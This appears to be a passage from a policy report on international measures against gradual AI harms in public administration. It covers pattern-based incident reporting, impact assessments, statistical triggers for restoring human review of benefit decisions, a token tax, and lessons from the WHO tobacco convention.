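An international reporting system could already accept cumulative harm under the OECD's 2024 definition, which covers a "series of events" and harm to communities. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) notes that one public repository is stricter and requires a "sudden" event. Binding rules are often narrower too. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds that recent regulation tends to define particular categories of harm instead of using the general term.

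A better system would let people report a pattern of incidents. A benefits ombudsman, for example, could file one report on 900 similar complaints, giving the period, the product and the suspected common cause. Gomez and colleagues built a framework for deciding which incidents need an international response, which groups incidents with the same root cause and assesses them together. They tried it on ten cases. In one, thousands of people used the Grok chatbot to make sexualised images of others without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. Each image might count as moderate harm, but the framework assesses them as a group. EU rules already require financial companies to group computer failures in a similar way.

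Their trial also exposed a weakness in how such systems grade harm. Neither the images nor chatbots' psychological effects reached level 4 on the five-level severity scale, the threshold for escalation, in any single category. Both scored 3 in several categories, but the scale has no way to add these scores together. The two cases were escalated only because the assessors also judged each cluster as a whole.

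Regulators would need staff to sort the reports, and a popular product could generate thousands. Governments could also misuse the system by reporting their critics' posts as a pattern of AI disinformation. Requiring evidence that AI contributed, and publishing who filed each report, would make such misuse harder.

### Impact assessment before public bodies adopt AI

An agreement could require public bodies to assess AI systems before adopting them, using the Council of Europe's HUDERIA method or a similar one. Assessing a system before adoption costs less than repairing it once thousands of people depend on it. Lourino Chemane, who leads work on Mozambique's national AI strategy, argued in New Delhi that AI policies need input from law, education, the social sciences and affected communities. Mozambique is one of the countries piloting UNESCO's approach, Digital Watch reports.

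In Canada, the result of an impact assessment determines how the federal government may use an automated system. Since 2020, federal departments have had to complete and publish a questionnaire before they use an automated system to make or support many kinds of decision. The answers place the system at one of four impact levels, and at the two highest levels a human must make the final decision. An international agreement could ask every party to set up a similar procedure and report how many systems it had assessed, changed or rejected.

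This tool works best for dehumanising treatment and discrimination, because assessors can ask in advance whether a claimant will get an explanation. It works less well for institutional erosion, because it is used on one system at a time, though a central register would let someone assess many systems together.

The main risk is that the assessment becomes a formality. A department that has already signed a contract has a strong reason to find the product acceptable, so the assessment should come before the purchase and someone outside the department should check it. Small towns may lack the expertise to assess products themselves, but they could share assessors or use a national assessment of a common product.

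### Triggers based on trends

Some harms are present all the time. Gomez and colleagues call them "standing conditions" because they have no clear beginning, no end and no single incident to investigate. Regulators would be responding constantly if they had to act whenever any user became dependent on a chatbot, but they might never respond if they waited for one severe event.

Gomez and colleagues adapt a method banks use to monitor fraud. Banks expect some fraud, so they record the normal level and raise an alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. A rule for AI could similarly require a response to an abnormal change in how common, serious or widespread a harm is. Companies and regulators would first have to agree on categories of harm, then monitor them continuously, and only then set thresholds. Establishing a reliable baseline could take years and would probably require data from several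 developers.

A harm that grows by 5% a year doubles in about 14 years, but it would never reach a trigger set at 10% growth in one year. Using the period before adoption as the baseline for every year would catch it, provided that somebody collected data in that period.

### Illustration: a benefits agency

Suppose a benefits agency starts using AI to prepare its decisions. All the numbers in this example are invented.

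| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that an official reviewed | 60% | 15% |
| Appeals that succeeded | 8% | 14% |
| Successful appeals out of 420 | 34 | 59 |

The fall in human review does not prove harm, since the agency may have stopped checking only simple cases. The rise in successful appeals is more worrying, because an independent tribunal found more of the contested decisions to be wrong. But 59 successes could follow 34 by luck, so the agency needs enough appeals to rule that out. The number needed in each period is approximately

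n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the success rate before AI (0.08) and p₂ is the rate after it (0.14). The value 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, meaning a 5% chance of seeing a difference when there is none. The value 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a rise of this size if it is real. The calculation is 7.84 × 0.194 / 0.0036, which gives about 420 appeals in each period. An agency with 2,000 appeals a year would have enough in two and a half months, while one with 200 a year would need just over two years.

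This test shows that the success rate changed, but not that AI changed it. Parliament might have amended the benefits law that year, or a charity might have started giving claimants free lawyers. The agency needs to compare its rate with that of another agency that applies the same law and faces the same tribunal but has not adopted AI. If the other agency's rate stayed at 8%, AI could plausibly have caused the whole six-point rise, but if it went up to 11%, AI could explain only about three points.

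Attributing a change to AI takes more data than detecting it because all four success rates are uncertain. With the same significance and power, each agency would need about 740 appeals per period to confirm a six-point difference, and about 3,200 to confirm a three-point one. The comparison could still be misleading if the first agency adopted AI because it was already in trouble. Introducing the software in randomly chosen offices first would largely avoid that problem.

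A clause based on these figures might read:

> A public body that uses AI to prepare benefit decisions shall publish every quarter the share of decisions that an official reviewed and the share of appeals that succeeded. If the success rate of appeals is at least four percentage points above its level before the body adopted AI, the body shall restore human review to its earlier level within 60 days. It may reduce review again once an independent auditor, using a comparable body without AI, finds that AI did not cause the rise.

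With 420 appeals in each period, a four-point trigger would catch a true six-point rise about 82% of the time. If nothing had changed, it would still go off by chance in about 1.6% of checks. Over 20 quarterly checks, a blameless agency would have up to a 28% chance of at least one false alarm.

A false alarm would cost money but do little lasting damage. If the agency makes 100,000 decisions a year and each review takes 20 minutes, raising the share of decisions reviewed from 15% back to 60% would take an extra 15,000 hours a year, or nine to ten full-time staff. Waiting for proof before restoring review would save that money but leave claimants with more wrong decisions in the meantime.

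The agency could also manipulate the figures by settling strong cases before the tribunal hears them, or by making the appeal form so difficult that fewer people use it. And the figures leave out people who never challenge a wrong decision. The clause would work better if the agency also had to publish the number of appeals per 1,000 decisions and let auditors examine a random sample.

Any government could adopt such a clause on its own. An international agreement would help mainly where a government would rather not publish the figures, since other parties could ask why they were missing. The clause would cover dehumanising treatment, discrimination and one part of institutional erosion, the loss of the agency's ability to make correct decisions, but the figures would not show whether the tribunal itself was still independent.

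### A right to a human decision

Unlike a trigger, which protects claimants as a group, a right lets one person act. Since 2018, EU data protection law has given people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly serious effects. The right has exceptions, for example where a national law authorises the process and provides safeguards.

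The word "solely" leaves a gap, because an agency can avoid the rule by adding an official who approves whatever the program recommends. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed part of this gap in a case about the German credit agency Schufa. It ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

An international clause could be more precise by entitling people to a decision by an official who has authority to overrule the AI, has read the file and gives reasons in their own words. This would take staff time and could delay payments to people who need them quickly. It might also favour confident claimants, since others may not know they can ask.

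Sahoo would reserve some important government decisions for human deliberation, whether or not anyone asks, to keep people practised in making them. Sahoo accepts that this would be slower. Sahoo also proposes budgets for preventing slow harms, and governments could not divert this money to the latest crisis. Rights of appeal work only while someone still has the skill to decide a case without the machine, and both ideas respond to that weakness.

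Pilots can also lose skill when they rely on autopilot. In 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often. A benefits agency could similarly have officials decide a random 5% of cases before seeing the AI's recommendation. This would preserve some of their skill and show how often they disagree with the AI.

### A tax on AI use

A right to a human decision does not help the officials the agency no longer employs. In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose taxing AI use as revenue from labour taxes falls. Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model processes, and developers often charge by the token. With a 10% tax, a developer would owe ten cents on every dollar of tokens it sold. The money would go to the customer's country, so countries without their own AI companies would also benefit.

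Cloud companies that run the models would check how many tokens the developers sold. If they could not verify the count, the authorities would tax the developer at an average rate for that type of model. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model itself. Irwin and colleagues concede that only inspection would work today, because the other two methods still have unsolved technical problems. Companies that run models on their own computers could avoid the tax more easily.

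International politics is another obstacle. The United States has threatened tariffs against countries that tax digital services, and Irwin and colleagues expect it could do the same in response to this tax. They suggest that a group of willing countries act together. To limit the damage to innovation, they would exempt small companies and phase the tax in once AI profits became very large.

A more basic difficulty is that the proposed token tax would do little to discourage companies from replacing people with AI. To avoid deterring investment, Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt. A company that replaced its bookkeepers with AI would therefore pay no token tax on the replacement, while a student who used a chatbot for homework would be taxed. The tax could still fund retraining or income support.

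The tax might also help only partly against gradual disempowerment. A government that relied on it would gain whenever people used more AI, including people who already depended on AI too much. But the government would also have some reason to keep its citizens prosperous, since only people with money can buy AI services. The tax would not restore the status and companionship that people lose with their jobs.

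### A framework treaty with later protocols

A framework convention is a treaty that sets general goals and creates a regular conference of its members, who can negotiate more detailed treaties called protocols. It suits problems that governments recognize but do not yet agree how to address. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, argue that a framework convention may be the most workable treaty for AI, but they warn that many earlier ones were ineffective. They recommend a hybrid that has a wide scope and imposes strong duties from the start on issues where governments already agree.

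*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) also reports a recommendation to list the planned protocols in advance, with deadlines. In a similar proposal, *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues list nine possible protocols on sharing AI's benefits, reducing its global risks and making legitimate decisions about it. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) instead proposes a single framework with annexes, which governments would negotiate through the UN's Global Dialogue.

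The World Internet Conference group proposes a UN platform under the General Assembly that could set standards, organise peer reviews and gradually introduce binding duties through conventions. The platform would also assess how well each country complied, so that breaches would damage that country's reputation. This could help address institutional erosion if the reviewers checked whether public offices could still explain their decisions. The group also wants a shared international database for tracing AI-generated content, which could expose forged videos before an election but could also help governments identify people who make satirical videos.

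The main drawback of a treaty is how long it takes. The Council of Europe began negotiating its AI convention in spring 2022 and took roughly two years, according to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), and ratifications are still pending. A new worldwide treaty would probably take longer and might duplicate duties that governments have already accepted elsewhere.

### What the tobacco convention achieved

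The World Internet Conference report mentions the WHO's tobacco convention only briefly, as one of its precedents. The convention deserves more attention because cigarettes also cause harm slowly, and nobody can trace a smoker's cancer to a particular packet. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer in 1950, but the WHO's member states did not call for a framework convention until 1996. They negotiated it from 2000 to 2003, and it took effect in 2005. It now has more than 180 parties, although the United States has signed but not ratified it.

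The tobacco convention was close to the hybrid that Villalobos and Maas recommend. Governments had three years to require health warnings covering at least 30% of the main sides of a packet, and five years to ban tobacco advertising. Countries whose constitutions protect such advertising could restrict it instead, and an AI treaty could make a similar exception where a duty affects free speech. The parties later added much of the detail through guidelines adopted at their conferences. They adopted the only protocol so far, on smuggling, in 2012, and it took effect in 2018.

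Tobacco use has fallen since then. The WHO estimates that about a third of adults used tobacco in 2000 and about a fifth in 2024. It is uncertain how much of this decline the convention caused. Gravely and colleagues compared 126 countries in *The Lancet Public Health* in 2017 and found that smoking fell further where governments had fully adopted more of the convention's main measures. But Hoffman and colleagues reported in the *BMJ* in 2019 that global cigarette consumption had not fallen any faster after 2003 than before. Consumption was lower than expected in rich countries and higher than expected in poorer ones, possibly because companies had shifted their marketing to poorer countries.

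The convention also gave small countries some protection against large companies. When Philip Morris challenged Uruguay's strict rules on cigarette packets, the arbitrators drew on the convention when they ruled for Uruguay in 2016. A small country that required AI companies to publish data on user dependence might value similar support.

### Where the comparison breaks

Doctors can count the deaths tobacco causes, and when negotiations on the tobacco treaty began, researchers had spent fifty years showing how the risk grew with the number of cigarettes smoked. No comparable evidence exists for harms from the use of AI in courts.

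The tobacco convention could aim for less smoking because cigarettes have almost no benefits. Few governments would sign a treaty that aimed for less use of AI. An AI treaty would have to distinguish harmful uses from helpful ones, which often involve similar products, like the two chatbots that researchers tested in Turkish schools. Cigarettes also change little in ten years, whereas AI developers release new models every few months, so an AI treaty should regulate effects rather than particular products.

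Parties to the tobacco convention must protect their health policies from the industry's commercial interests. Governments that regulate AI can't keep the same distance from industry, because they need companies' records and access to their models. An AI treaty would also often have to restrain the governments themselves. Tobacco control can face this conflict of interest too, as in China, where a state monopoly makes the cigarettes, but it would be the normal case for agreements on institutional erosion.

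Given these differences, an agreement would do better to start with duties that governments could already check, such as publishing figures on human review and appeals. A later protocol could cover loss of autonomy once better measures exist. The tobacco convention took nine years to go from the first formal request to entry into force. At that pace, a treaty that governments requested in Geneva in 2027 would take effect in 2036, so public bodies would need to start collecting baseline data long before then.
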